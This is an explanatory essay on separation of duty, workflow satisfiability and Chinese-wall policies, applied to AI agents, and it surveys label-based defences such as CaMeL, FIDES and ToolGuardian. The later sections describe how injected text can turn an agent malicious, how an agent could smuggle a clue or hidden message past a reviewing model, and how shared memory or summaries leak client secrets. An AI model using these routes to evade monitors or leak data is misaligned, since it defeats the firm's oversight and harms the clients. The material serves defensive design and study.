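Even stable identifiers fail if they identify the wrong thing. Suppose the firm needs 20 chairs. In a single order, whoever authorises the purchase can't pay for it. But the agents could divide it into two orders for ten chairs each, from the same supplier:

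| Step | PO-21 | PO-22 |
|---|---|---|
| authorise the order | Ana | Ben |
| record the delivery | Chen | Chen |
| authorise the payment | Ben | Ana |

Each order passes every check, but across the whole purchase, Ana has both ordered and paid, and so has Ben. Two agents trying to clear a backlog may settle into this exchange without planning to, because the rule permits it. Splitting a purchase also defeats limits on amounts. If orders above \$5,000 need a second approval, an \$8,000 purchase can go through as two \$4,000 orders with one approval each.

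The obvious fix is to key the record to the original purchase request, so that both orders share a history. Simon and Zurko's definition allows for this with its phrase "collection of targets". In a similar case from Sandhu, the supervisor who opened an account must not approve cheques drawn on it, and the system identifies that supervisor by following the link from the cheque to the account. Somebody still has to decide what the collection includes. If it includes everything from one supplier, Ana's order for paper in January prevents her from paying for Ben's chairs in March. The agent shouldn't choose the grouping, since it could then put the two orders in separate groups again.

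### Why this family suits agents

These rules fit agents better than limits on roles do, mainly because nobody has to predict what an agent will do. The system only has to recognise the few actions the rules cover when the agent attempts them. A transaction control expression does prescribe a sequence of steps, but these are the steps for processing a purchase order, which the firm knows in advance, not the agent's plan.

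Line 1 also stays in the record if the agent closes its session and opens another with the payments role, if the platform takes away one role and grants another, or if Ana starts a fresh agent with no memory of the first. Starting more agents doesn't help her avoid the constraint either, as long as the system attributes them all to her. Correct attribution isn't guaranteed even for people. Simon and Zurko warn that Adage can't confirm it has found all of a person's login identities, so administrators have to check by other means.

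Adage's history rules reduce the need for role switching. Roles stay active until the user logs out or drops them, and Simon and Zurko argue that this gives the user no extra power because the history rules permit the same actions either way. They make an exception for malicious programs, which can misuse any active role, so a user may have to confirm the activation of a powerful role. An agent that reads hostile email poses the same danger. The history of PO-17 can't stop the agent from creating a false order, PO-24, which has no history yet, but limiting the agent's permissions still helps.

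### Where it breaks

Some influence on a purchase is never recorded as a step. Ana's agent might message Ben's agent that the chairs have arrived and ask it to record the delivery. If Ben's agent does so without checking, the log correctly names Ben, and the rule counts two parties even though all the information came from one. Logging every tool call wouldn't fix this, because the log would contain the message but the rule doesn't count persuasion as a step. Ben's agent needs its own evidence of the delivery, such as a scan from the warehouse.

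Much of an agent's work also involves things that have no identifier like an order number. An agent may edit a paragraph in a shared document, run a command that changes hundreds of files, or paste figures from one spreadsheet into another. If the system treats the whole document as the object, two people who edited different pages would block each other. If it treats each paragraph as an object, the history is lost when someone merges two of them. Firms can avoid the problem by turning the work into something like a form, where that is possible. For example, a proposed change to a program can have a number and a list of reviewers, but a conversation usually can't.

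The hardest failures involve conflicts that nobody has listed. Nash and Poland discuss Jueneman's example of a user who should not process data about themselves. The link is indirect, and they doubt that a standard product could predict such cases. On PO-17, the supplier might belong to Ana's brother. Or her agent might change the supplier's bank details so that when Chen pays a correct invoice in good faith, the money goes to Ana. Changing bank details isn't one of the four steps, and it changes the supplier's record, not PO-17. Once somebody has thought of this, the firm can link the two objects and add another conflicting pair, but an agent with many tools may find an equivalent route that isn't on the list.

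## Keeping a task completable under separation rules

A history-based check does not test whether anyone eligible will be left to do the remaining steps, so an order can stall even though every step taken on it was permitted.

PO-17 shows how. As in the six-line log, three different people must authorise the order, record the delivery and authorise the payment, while recording the invoice conflicts with nothing. This time, each employee has only some of the rights:

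| Step | Who may do it | A plan that finishes | A plan that gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| authorise the order | Ana, Ben | Ana | Ana |
| record the delivery | Ben, Chen | Ben | Chen |
| record the invoice | Ana, Ben, Chen | Ana | Ben |
| authorise the payment | Chen | Chen | nobody |

In the last column, the rule lets Chen record the delivery because Chen has no earlier entry on PO-17. When the payment falls due, the rule bars Chen, and neither Ana nor Ben has the right to pay. By then the goods have arrived and the firm owes the supplier money. If Ben authorises the order, PO-17 can no longer be completed after that first step, because only Chen can then record the delivery and only Chen has the right to pay.

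### The workflow satisfiability problem

Researchers call the general question the workflow satisfiability problem. It has a set of steps, a set of parties and, for each step $s$, a set $A(s)$ of the parties who may carry it out. A plan $\pi$ assigns one party to each step. The plan is valid if $\pi(s) \in A(s)$ for every step and it satisfies every constraint. The two basic constraints on a pair of steps are

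$$\pi(s) \ne \pi(s') \quad \text{(separation of duty)}, \qquad \pi(s) = \pi(s') \quad \text{(binding of duty)}$$

and the problem asks whether any valid plan exists. For PO-17, the rights allow $2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 1 = 12$ plans. The constraints leave three of them, which differ only in who records the invoice.

Binding of duty requires the same party to perform both steps, usually because that party already knows the case or because the firm wants few people to see the data. *A Reference Monitor for Workflow Systems with Constrained Task Execution* (Crampton, 2005) describes a purchase in which whoever creates the order must also sign for the goods. That rule would make fraud easy on PO-17, but in Crampton's example a second person countersigns the delivery note.

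In *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems*, Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri (1999) used a planner to compute all the valid assignments of roles to steps, and then of users, before the work starts. In their example, a clerk prepares a cheque for a tax refund, two managers approve it, a third manager collects the decisions and a different clerk issues the cheque. Planning time can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but they expected it to be acceptable because workflows have few steps and a firm may run the same one tens of thousands of times. They also skipped planning users for any role with more than enough members to give every step a different person.

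Crampton preferred testing whether any valid plan exists to listing them all, because the list soon becomes very long. In a five-step workflow with five constraints, he counted 10 valid plans for 4 users and 1,271,616 for 32 users.

### Why the problem is hard in theory and usually easy in practice

Wang and Li (2007) proved in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* that the problem is NP-hard even if the only constraints are that certain pairs of steps need different people. Like the proof for static exclusions, theirs uses graph colouring, but with steps as the dots and people as the colours. The result applies to any system that lets a firm specify who may do each step and which steps to separate.

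The hard cases in this proof have many more steps than people, whereas most firms have many more people than steps. Wang and Li therefore asked how the difficulty depends on the number of steps, $m$. Suppose at least $m$ people may do a particular step. The other $m-1$ steps can use up at most $m-1$ of them, so somebody is always left, and the search can ignore that step until the end. Only steps with fewer than $m$ eligible people need a search, and there are fewer than $m^m$ ways to fill them. With separation constraints alone, this gives a running time of

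$$O(m^{m+1}\, n)$$

where $n$ is the size of the whole input. The number of employees affects only $n$, so it does relatively little harm. Wang and Li showed that a bound of this general kind also holds when the firm adds binding constraints.

Later work extended the result to user-independent constraints, which a plan still satisfies if the people in it swap places throughout. "Different people must order and pay" is user-independent, but "Ana and Ben, who are married, must not order and pay between them" isn't, because a plan in which Ana orders and Chen pays would break the rule if Ben and Chen swapped places. According to *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016), almost all constraints that matter in access control are user-independent.

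Cohen, Crampton and Gagarin (2013), in *Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, gave an algorithm for this class with running time

$$O^*(2^{m \log m})$$

where the star hides a factor that grows only polynomially with the input. They also showed that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to something that grows more slowly than $m \log m$, unless a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles is false. With logarithms to base 2, the main factor is $m^m$, which is 256 for four steps, 10 billion for ten and about $10^{26}$ for twenty. The bound is reassuring for a purchase order but promises little for a long workflow.

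Practical methods do much better than these figures suggest, because they don't try people one by one. Karapetyan, Gagarin and Gutin (2014), in *Pattern Backtracking Algorithm for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with User-Independent Constraints*, sort plans into classes whose number depends only on the number of steps. Each class in effect specifies which steps go to the same person, without naming the person. PO-17's four steps can be grouped in 15 ways, and the constraints leave four. One of those needs four people, so this firm has three groupings to try. For each, the program only has to match groups of steps to people with the right permissions. Ten steps have 115,975 groupings, while a firm with 2,000 employees can assign them to people in about $10^{33}$ ways.

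General-purpose solvers can use the same two-level structure, as Karapetyan, Parkes and colleagues (2016) showed in *Pattern-Based Approach to the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with User-Independent Constraints*. A firm can therefore describe its workflow to an existing solver instead of writing a special algorithm. Crampton and colleagues expect less success in finding practical algorithms for the user authorization query, the problem of choosing roles for a session.

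Constraints that depend on particular people remain harder. Wang and Li proved that if a firm can define arbitrary relations between people, such as kinship, a fast algorithm for small $m$ is unlikely to exist. But Crampton, Crowston and colleagues (2012), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Workflow Satisfiability in the Presence of Seniority Constraints*, found positive results for rules that depend on who outranks whom. Karapetyan and Gutin (2021), in *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers*, allow arbitrary constraints and conclude that solvers can handle most practical cases with suitable formulations. Their theoretical guarantee holds only if a workflow has a reasonable number of user-dependent constraints and each adds only limited branching to the search.

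### Refusing a step that leads to a dead end

A reference monitor can avoid the dead end on PO-17 by looking ahead. Crampton calls a monitor "completion compliant" if it grants a request only when the requester has the right, no constraint forbids the step, and the workflow can still finish afterwards. To check that the workflow can still finish, the monitor treats the half-finished order as a new workflow in which only the party who did each completed step is eligible for it. It then makes the requester the only eligible party for the requested step and checks whether a valid plan remains.

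When Chen asks to record the delivery on PO-17, the test provisionally assigns that step to Chen. Only Chen can pay, and different people must do the two steps, so no valid plan remains and the monitor refuses the request. Ben can still record the delivery, and Chen can then pay.

Crampton claimed that his algorithm for this test runs in polynomial time and guarantees completion. It works through the constrained pairs of steps and discards anyone who has no possible partner for the other step. This finds the dead end on PO-17, but checking pairs can miss others. Suppose only Ana and Ben are at work and both have every right. Each pair of conflicting steps has a valid assignment, with Ana on one step and Ben on the other, so the algorithm reports that the order can finish. It can't, because three steps all conflict with one another and need three different people. Wang and Li's hardness result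 makes a fast, exact test unlikely, because such a test for separation constraints would also solve every other problem in NP quickly. A monitor that must guarantee completion has to run one of the exact methods.

This check takes more computation than scanning a log, although very little for four steps. A more serious problem is that the monitor needs a list of every remaining step and everyone's current rights, and its answer may be out of date as soon as an administrator changes a role. It also has to refuse people who have broken no rule. Chen may record deliveries and has done nothing on PO-17, so the refusal will look like a fault unless the monitor gives a reason. A reply such as "Ben can record this delivery" would give an agent something more useful to do than retry.

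Crampton mentions that other researchers have considered overriding a constraint when a workflow can't finish. On PO-17, an override would let Chen pay for a delivery that only Chen has confirmed. It would also reward anyone who deliberately got an order stuck.

### Obstruction

Some workflows can still finish after a bad assignment, but only in a way the firm doesn't want. In *Obstruction-Free Authorization Enforcement*, Basin, Burri and Karjoth (2011) call a workflow obstructed if the business process allows some next task that the rules let nobody carry out. A deadlock is the extreme case, in which no next task is possible.

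Suppose that once the chairs arrive, the firm may either pay for them or return them, and that Ana and Ben can both arrange a return. If Chen records the delivery, nobody can pay, but the order can still finish with a return. A monitor that only checks whether some valid ending exists would let Chen record the delivery, and the firm would have to return the chairs even if it wanted them. An obstruction-free monitor has to keep both endings available, so it would stop Chen from recording the delivery.

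Basin and colleagues require such a monitor to be at least as strict as the authorisation policy. The sequence of tasks must also offer exactly the same choices with the monitor as without it, so the monitor may restrict who does a task but not which tasks are possible. Deciding whether such a monitor exists is NP-hard, and the exact method they sketch takes time that is double exponential in the number of users and constraints.

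They therefore offer approximations. The basic one tries to assign one fixed person to each task so that every separation and binding constraint holds across the whole workflow. Any assignment it finds is safe to use, but it may find none even when a suitable monitor exists. For example, if the firm separates paying from returning and only Chen may do either, the approximation fails because it requires two people, even though a single order never needs both tasks. A faster, polynomial-time version gives good results when there are many users and the firm distributes rights evenly among them, so it is a poor fit for a firm with three employees, only one of whom can pay.

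### Absent parties

A valid plan may depend on somebody who goes on holiday. Wang and Li define three levels of resilience to the absence of up to $t$ people:

- **Static:** the absences occur before the work starts, and everyone else stays until it ends.
- **Decremental:** people may leave at any point and don't return, with at most $t$ departures in total.
- **Dynamic:** people may leave and return, with at most $t$ away at any moment.

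The order of assignments matters when people can leave partway through. In Wang and Li's example, two steps need different people. Alice can do either step, Bob only the first and Carl only the second. If Alice does the first step and Carl leaves, nobody can finish. If Bob does the first step, either Alice or Carl can finish, so it is better to keep the most versatile person in reserve.

PO-17 has no resilience, since it needs three people and the firm has three. If the firm hires Dina and gives her every right, any one of the four can be away for the whole order, or leave halfway, and the others can finish if the monitor assigns the steps well. But hiring Dina doesn't achieve the dynamic level. Suppose Ana is away on the first day and Ben authorises the order. If Chen is away after that, Dina has to record the delivery, and then nobody present can pay. Having Dina authorise the order instead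 doesn't help, because only Chen could then pay. A real firm could often wait for Chen to come back, but the definition doesn't allow this.

Checking static resilience is NP-hard. Checking the other two levels is PSPACE-complete, so they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Wang and Li model these two levels as a game in which one player assigns steps and an opponent removes people. With four steps and four employees, a program can check every possible sequence of moves.

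Binding of duty makes resilience harder to achieve, because if the person who did the first step leaves, nobody else is allowed to do the second. For agents, a binding to one running process would fail at the next crash or restart. Binding to the accountable party instead would avoid this, since a new agent of the same party could take over.

### Plentiful agents and scarce parties

A workflow that agents carry out can run short of eligible parties even though a platform can create another agent in seconds. The useful supply is the number of accountable parties, and issuing more identities doesn't increase it.

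The look-ahead test and the decision rule must count in the same way. Suppose the test counts identities and the decision rule counts accountable parties. Chen's agent asks to record the delivery, and the test permits the step because it finds ten other agents with the payments role. But all ten belong to Chen, so the decision rule refuses every one of them when the payment falls due. PO-17 then cannot be completed, which is the outcome the test was supposed to prevent.

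Counting accountable parties instead of individual agents adds little difficulty to checking whether a workflow can be completed. *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (2015) covers workflows in which users belong to groups and a constraint depends only on which steps go to the same group. If each group contains all the agents of one accountable party, such a constraint can set how many parties must take part, which is what the firm needs. An algorithm can still solve the problem quickly when there are few steps.

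A limit of $t$ absences is reasonable for people who fall ill independently, but an outage at one model provider can remove hundreds of agents at once. A workflow that is resilient to the loss of any five agents may still stop when that provider fails.

Satisfiability doesn't measure workload either. Every order in a backlog of 400 may have a valid plan, but if Chen must personally check each payment and each check takes five minutes, the backlog needs about 33 hours of Chen's time, however quickly the agents finish the other steps. Firms in this position will be tempted to let Chen's agent approve payments unsupervised, which clears the backlog but removes the human judgement they were relying on.

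### When the agent changes the plan

The theory assumes that somebody knows the set of steps in advance. An agent may revise its plan after each tool call, but most revisions are harmless. A step that carries no constraint and is open to any party, such as reading a catalogue, can't cause a dead end, so the monitor can leave it out. An agent might therefore make 200 tool calls on PO-17 while $m$ stays at 4.

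An agent can make a task impossible to complete by adding a step that the rules restrict. Suppose Ana has authorised PO-17, the supplier runs out of the chairs, and Ana's agent proposes a different model at a higher price. The firm requires the person who authorises such an amendment to be different from whoever ordered, whoever records the delivery and whoever pays. The four steps now need four different people, but there are only three employees. The order can't be completed, even though every earlier decision was correct for the steps known at the time.

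One response is to rerun the test whenever the plan changes. The planner in Bertino and colleagues' system does this when a task runs more often than the specification allowed, and may do so when a task aborts. For agents, the test should run before the new plan takes effect, so that the monitor can reject the amendment or send it to a manager while cancelling is still easy. The firm can also list likely extra steps in advance, since Crampton's model allows optional and repeated steps. A monitor that reserves a person for a possible amendment would still have someone eligible if the amendment came, but it would refuse more requests on orders that never need one.

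When steps can repeat, a workflow needs a rule for how long a constraint lasts. Basin and colleagues let a workflow contain release points, events after which the monitor no longer takes into account who did the earlier steps. This makes sense if the firm abandons a purchase and starts it again with new people. But an amendment must not count as a release point, for the same reason that resetting a signature must not erase it from the log. The agent also must not be able to trigger a release through its choice of steps.

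A firm can also state the rule without mentioning steps. Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2005), in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, note that a firm can write a policy for a whole task, such as "either a manager or two different clerks", before anyone has designed the steps. Such a policy still applies after an agent changes the steps, and the monitor can test it just before the payment by looking at who has taken part. But a headcount alone doesn't prevent fraud, so the firm still needs a short list of steps that must go to different parties. It must rerun the look-ahead test whenever an agent adds to that list.

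## The Chinese wall model: what an agent may read and write after earlier reads

The Chinese wall model restricts what one party may learn, using a record of past actions similar to the one the PO-17 rules use to restrict who may act on an order. It comes from the code of practice for analysts who advise companies, under which an analyst who knows one bank's secrets may not advise a competing bank. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized this practice. In Britain, the stock exchange's rules on Chinese walls had the force of law, and a firm that enforced them properly had a defence against certain criminal charges.

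### The read rule and the write rule

Each file in the model concerns one company. A company dataset contains all the files about that company, and a conflict class contains the datasets of competing companies. A separate dataset holds sanitised information, disguised so that readers can't tell which company it came from. This dataset is the only one in its conflict class, so anyone may read it.

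Let $N$ be the record of access, a set of pairs $(s, o)$ that each mean party $s$ has had access to file $o$. Party $s$ may read file $o$ only if

$$ds(o') = ds(o) \ \text{ or } \ class(o') \ne class(o) \quad \text{for every } (s, o') \in N$$

where $ds$ gives a file's dataset and $class$ its conflict class. The party may write to $o$ only if the read rule permits access and

$$ds(o') = ds(o) \ \text{ or } \ ds(o') = \text{sanitised} \quad \text{for every } (s, o') \in N$$

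Suppose Ana is now a consultant at a firm with three clients: Bank A, Bank B and an oil company. The banks form one conflict class and the oil company another. She makes six requests in turn:

| Ana's request | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the oil company's file | Permit | She has read nothing yet |
| 2. Write to the oil company's file | Permit | She has read no other dataset |
| 3. Read Bank A's file | Permit | Banks and oil companies are in different classes |
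| 4. Read Bank B's file | Deny | She has read a competing bank's file |
| 5. Write to the oil company's file | Deny | She has also read Bank A's file |
| 6. Write to Bank A's file | Deny | She has also read the oil company's file |

Nobody had to assign Ana to Bank A in advance. If she had read Bank B's file first, the system would have refused her Bank A's file instead. The system therefore checks each request when it is made, and the same request can get different answers depending on earlier reads, as requests 2 and 5 do.

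Letting consultants choose their clients freely can leave a client without a consultant. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many consultants as there are companies in its largest class, but this number may not be enough. In their example, five consultants each work for a different car maker, but all five also choose the same oil company, so none of them may read a second oil company's files. This is the same kind of dead end as on PO-17.

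### Why reading restricts writing

The read rule alone doesn't prevent one person from getting both banks' secrets. Suppose Ana has read the files of Bank A and the oil company, and Ben has read those of Bank B and the oil company. In an example from Sandhu, a program Ana runs contains hidden malicious code that copies Bank A's plans into the oil company's file. Ben opens that file for his ordinary work and now has information about both banks. Ana and Ben have both obeyed the read rule, and neither knows about the leak.

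The write rule stops the copy, because Ana's program can't write to the oil company's file once she has read Bank A's. Brewer and Nash prove that under this rule, unsanitised information never leaves its own company's dataset.

Sandhu objected that the model's restriction on writing is unacceptable. A party that has read two datasets can't write at all, so a consultant with two clients can't save a report for either of them. *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992), the journal version of his paper, adds that even a consultant with one client can't write public information. A firm could use such a system for reading confidential files but little else.

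### Sandhu's remedy

Sandhu traced the problem to applying one rule to both people and the programs that act for them. Ana needs to write for two clients, but none of her programs needs to write for both. Sandhu therefore tracks what each person has read and restricts what each program may write.

Every file and program has a label with one entry for each conflict class. The entry names a company, or is $\bot$ if there is no information from that class. In this example the first entry is for banks and the second for oil companies. One label dominates another if they agree wherever the second is not $\bot$:

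$$l_1 \ge l_2 \iff l_1[k] = l_2[k] \ \text{ or } \ l_2[k] = \bot \quad \text{for every class } k$$

Suppose $l_1 = [\text{Bank A}, \text{Oil}]$ and $l_2 = [\text{Bank A}, \bot]$. Then $l_1 \ge l_2$, because the first entries are equal and the second entry of $l_2$ is $\bot$. The reverse is false, because $l_1$ names an oil company and $l_2$ doesn't.

A program may read a file if the program's label dominates the file's, and may write to a file if the file's label dominates the program's. A program with label $l_1$ can therefore read Bank A's file but can't write to it, since the oil company's secrets might go with the text. Information can flow from $l_2$ to $l_1$ and not back. (One example in the journal version has this direction reversed, which contradicts the paper's own rules for reading and writing.)

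These labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a unique lowest label that dominates both. For $[\text{Bank A}, \bot]$ and $[\bot, \text{Oil}]$, that label is $[\text{Bank A}, \text{Oil}]$. For $[\text{Bank A}, \bot]$ and $[\text{Bank B}, \bot]$, no ordinary label dominates both, because an entry can hold only one bank. Sandhu adds a top label, SYSHIGH, for such forbidden mixtures and never gives it to a program.

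Ana also has a label, which rises as she reads and never falls. Once it reaches $[\text{Bank A}, \text{Oil}]$, she can start programs with that label or any label below it. To write the oil company's report, she starts a program with the label $[\bot, \text{Oil}]$. The program can read and write the oil company's file but can't open Bank A's, so any code hidden in the program can't steal Bank A's data.

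The person still needs a label. Brewer and Nash warned that if the read rule applied separately to each combination of person and program, a consultant could read one bank's files through one program and a competitor's through another. In Sandhu's scheme, the system refuses to let Ana read Bank B's file because doing so would raise her own label to SYSHIGH.

Sandhu also disagrees with Brewer and Nash about whether Bell-LaPadula, the standard model of military secrecy, can express a Chinese wall. Brewer and Nash said it can't, because it fixes in advance what each person may read. If Ben fell ill, his manager couldn't tell from Ana's military clearance whether she had already read Bank A's files. Sandhu's rising label records what she has read, and he applies Bell-LaPadula's own read and write rules to programs. He concedes in a footnote that the original model is inadequate without such labels,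 so the dispute is partly about whether a model with them still counts as Bell-LaPadula.

### Conflicts that spread and conflicts that overlap

In *On the Chinese Wall Model*, Kessler (1992) instead lets consultants keep writing by relaxing the write rule and allowing the set of conflicts to grow, which he calls "building more Chinese Walls". For instance, if Ana writes to the oil company's file after reading Bank A's, that file may now contain Bank A's secrets. The system can treat the file as conflicting with Bank B from then on and keep Ben out. Kessler proves that under his rules nobody can get sensitive information from two conflicting objects.

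The drawback is that Ben loses access because of something Ana did. Capozucca, Horne and colleagues (2024) point out in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* that such a policy makes the whole system more restrictive as people write. Agents would probably make this worse, because an agent that updates hundreds of files a day could create hundreds of new conflicts.

Conflict classes are also a simplification. Capozucca and colleagues credit T. Y. Lin with pointing out in 1989 that conflict need not be transitive. Suppose a supermarket chain has a banking arm. It competes with Bank A and with a rival grocer, but Bank A and the grocer don't compete with each other. If all three are in one class, anyone who has read Bank A's files is needlessly barred from working for the grocer. If they are in separate classes, the model misses a real conflict. Lin instead lists the conflicting pairs directly. Sandhu's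 labels can adapt by becoming sets of companies that contain no conflicting pair, with SYSHIGH for every other set.

### Write permission that disappears

In the run with six requests, Ana lost her permission to write to the oil company's file when she read Bank A's. Capozucca and three colleagues found that Brewer and Nash's paper handles this revocation only implicitly and supports two interpretations of "write". Under the first, writing to a file also grants permission to read it, so the system adds the file to $N$. Under the second, a person who has read nothing has no client's secrets to leak yet, so she may add text to any file without an entry in $N$. The four researchers disagree about which interpretation is right, but they show that a system can safely use both.

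They also make the revocation explicit with a second record, $W$, of current write permissions. If Ana may write to the oil company's file and asks to read Bank A's, the system can safely either refuse the read or grant it and delete her write permission from $W$. They suggest warning her first, since she may prefer to keep writing.

Capozucca and colleagues used an automated solver and a proof assistant to verify tightened versions of all four of Brewer and Nash's theorems. The theorem on information flow was the hardest because the 1989 paper never defined a flow. They adapted Kessler's definition, in which one party reads a file and writes to a second file, another party reads the second and writes to a third, and so on. Such a chain can carry information even if its steps are never all permitted at the same time, so an audit of current permissions may miss it. Their proof covers flows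 between files, but they leave open whether it extends to people who receive information about two competitors indirectly.

The solver also found a plausible design error. If the system tests only the read rule when Ana opens Bank A's file and leaves her old write permission in place, she can still copy Bank A's plans into the oil company's file. An agent platform would make the same mistake if it issued a token for writing to one client's file and then let the agent read another client's file while the token was still valid.

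### Agents behind the wall

An agent is the kind of program Sandhu's version was built for, since the text it reads can redirect it. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes the worst case, in which the text an agent reads eventually turns it malicious. Anything in the agent's context window could then end up in any later tool call, so the agent's label has to cover everything it has read.

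The simplest arrangement that satisfies the rule is one agent instance per dataset. Ana can run one agent with the label $[\text{Bank A}, \bot]$ and another with $[\bot, \text{Oil}]$, and each can write to its own client's file. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the same policy as an example, with one sub-agent per customer and access only to that customer's data. In the paper's system, ELBA, an agent acts by writing small programs in a typed language like Haskell. The type checker serves as a reference monitor and rejects programs that break the policy before they run, so much of the access decision is made before the agent acts. An agent can give a sub-agent a stricter policy than its own but not a looser one.

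Persistent memory can undo this separation. Suppose all the firm's agents load a shared memory store when they start. Ana's agent for Bank A saves a note there that the client plans to close 40 branches, and Ben's agent for Bank B then reads it. The store has the same role as the oil company's file in Sandhu's example, but this leak requires no malicious code, because the agent is meant to save useful notes. The firm can prevent the leak by giving each note the label of the agent that wrote it and loading only the notes that the new agent may read.

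Shared summaries cause the same problem. An agent that has read about both Bank A and the oil company might write in the oil company's weekly summary that the company's main lender is short of cash, simply because this seems relevant. The summary needs the label $[\text{Bank A}, \text{Oil}]$, and Ben is not allowed to read it.

A coordinating agent is harder to fix. Many systems have one agent that divides a task among others and merges their results. If it reads one result about Bank A and another about Bank B, its label would have to be SYSHIGH, so the system must block it from reading the second. Limiting each result to yes or no doesn't help much, because one bit is enough to reveal whether Bank A intends to bid for a competitor.

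### Who could certify a summary as sanitised

The model exempts sanitised information from its restrictions. If a summary of Bank A's file counted as sanitised, both the coordinator and Ben could read it. Brewer and Nash say that disguising a company's data works only if there is enough data to prevent readers from inferring its source. They set this inference problem aside and assume that sanitisation is possible because firms had managed it in practice. Capozucca and colleagues also treat it as a separate question.

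With few companies in a class, removing the names achieves little. Suppose a summary reports that the firm's two banking clients plan to close an average of 30 branches each. Ben knows that Bank B plans to close 20, so he can work out Bank A's figure:

$$2 \times 30 - 20 = 40$$

Whether the summary is safe therefore depends on what its readers already know, as well as on its wording.

The agent that wrote the summary can't certify it, since Bank A's file may have contained an instruction to leave in a clue. A second model would have to read the same summary, and possibly the same file, so an attacker could target both models. The second model might catch a name left in by accident, but nobody could show that it catches everything. Ana can compare the summary with Bank A's file, but she isn't allowed to know what Ben knows about Bank B. The firm would need someone who is allowed to see both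 sides, such as a compliance officer, and that person would still struggle to detect a message hidden in the choice of words.

A short conventional program is easier to certify, for the same reasons as a narrow tool in the Clark-Wilson model. For example, it could release only averages that cover at least ten companies, and no free text. People can review and test this rule, but they must also consider averages in combination, because if two averages differ only in that one includes an extra company, together they reveal that company's figure. The program's output would contain far less than the summaries firms want from a model. For a model's free text, the safe default is to keep the labels of everything the model read.

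### Systems that track where data came from

Several recent agent systems label data and check the labels before later tool calls. They are designed mainly to defend against prompt injection rather than conflicts between clients, but their mechanism is similar to Sandhu's.

CaMeL separates the agent's plan from the data it handles and restricts how outside data can influence the agent's actions (*From Agent Traces to Trust*, 2026). According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a CaMeL label records which sources have influenced a value and which parties may read it. A special interpreter updates the labels as the agent's program runs. The restriction makes the agent less flexible. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that the agent can write only in a subset of Python without user-defined functions, and that labels are lost once a value enters the model's conversation, for example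 in a summary. Zhou and colleagues report that their own system, ELBA, completes more tasks than CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks against agents that use tools.

FIDES, built by Microsoft researchers and described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives every piece of data one label for confidentiality and another for integrity, meaning whether it came from a trusted source. When the model reads a tool's result, the conversation takes on the result's labels, and fixed rules determine which calls the agent may still make. To keep the agent from losing permissions unnecessarily, FIDES can store a result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. If the model needs a fact from the result, a second model without tools can extract an answer in a fixed format.

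With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. When the policy checks were on, it completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with o1. When the checks were off, the extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3 per cent. These are good results for injection, but the models are now old and the tests didn't measure whether one client's secrets reach a competitor.

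Hidden variables give the coordinating agent a partial solution. It could tell a tool to file Bank A's result in Bank A's folder and Bank B's in Bank B's, without reading either. This works for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, in which the same sequence of calls is right whatever the data contain. It fails if the coordinator has to compare the banks, because it then needs to know what the results contain.

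The usual labels in CaMeL and FIDES don't represent conflicts of interest. In one of the confidentiality schemes that Costa and colleagues describe, a label lists who may read the data, and combining two pieces of data keeps only the readers on both lists. Suppose Ana and Chen may read Bank A's files, and Ben and Chen may read Bank B's. A summary of both gets the label {Chen}, so Chen may read it. A Chinese wall forbids this. It lets Chen choose either bank first and then blocks access to the other's files, whereas a list of readers doesn't change when somebody reads a file.

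Labels for agents are also imprecise. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES against NeuroTaint, a tracker introduced in the same paper. In 40 scenarios with implicit control flow, where data influence what the agent does without being copied into the call, FIDES detected 17 and NeuroTaint 37. No monitor that watches a single run can detect every influence of this kind. In 140 control scenarios where nothing flowed, FIDES wrongly reported a flow in 94 and NeuroTaint in one. The exact gap deserves some caution because NeuroTaint's developers designed the comparison. Both kinds of error matter for a wall, since missed flows leak a client's secrets and false reports block legitimate work.

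False flows accumulate because a cautious system gives each output the labels of everything the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label. Under Sandhu's scheme, reading a single shared inbox with messages from both banks would take an agent to SYSHIGH. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method meant to remove the labels of inputs that didn't affect a call. In its tests on AgentDojo, the method removed more unnecessary labels than any of seven earlier methods, the best of which removed 38.3 per cent and the others at most 15.7 per cent. It also kept the labels of almost all the attack cases. That may be acceptable for filtering attacks, but a firm that promises a bank confidentiality has to worry about the remaining cases.

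*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) checks sequences of calls instead of labels on data. It first vets each tool, then checks each call against the task and the calls before it. In its case study, an agent may query a database and may update a GitHub project, but it may not update the project after querying the database, because the update could leak the database records. ClawLess has a similar rule, under which reading a sensitive file permanently removes the agent's permission to send data over an outbound connection. This rule is close to the revocation that Capozucca and colleagues made explicit.

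ToolGuardian classified all 20 of its runtime scenarios correctly, but Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that the set was small and that they designed it together with the rules. A version without the rules about combinations got four of the eight multi-step scenarios wrong. Vetting was less accurate. At its best setting, it rejected six of eight malicious tools and restricted the other two, but it also restricted all eight harmless tools, which is the clearest sign of lost usefulness.

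Unlike a Chinese wall, the rules in ToolGuardian and ClawLess mainly check whether sensitive data may leave the system. An agent may read Bank A's file, then Bank B's, and write an internal report for Ben without sending anything outside, in which case a rule against external transmission doesn't apply.

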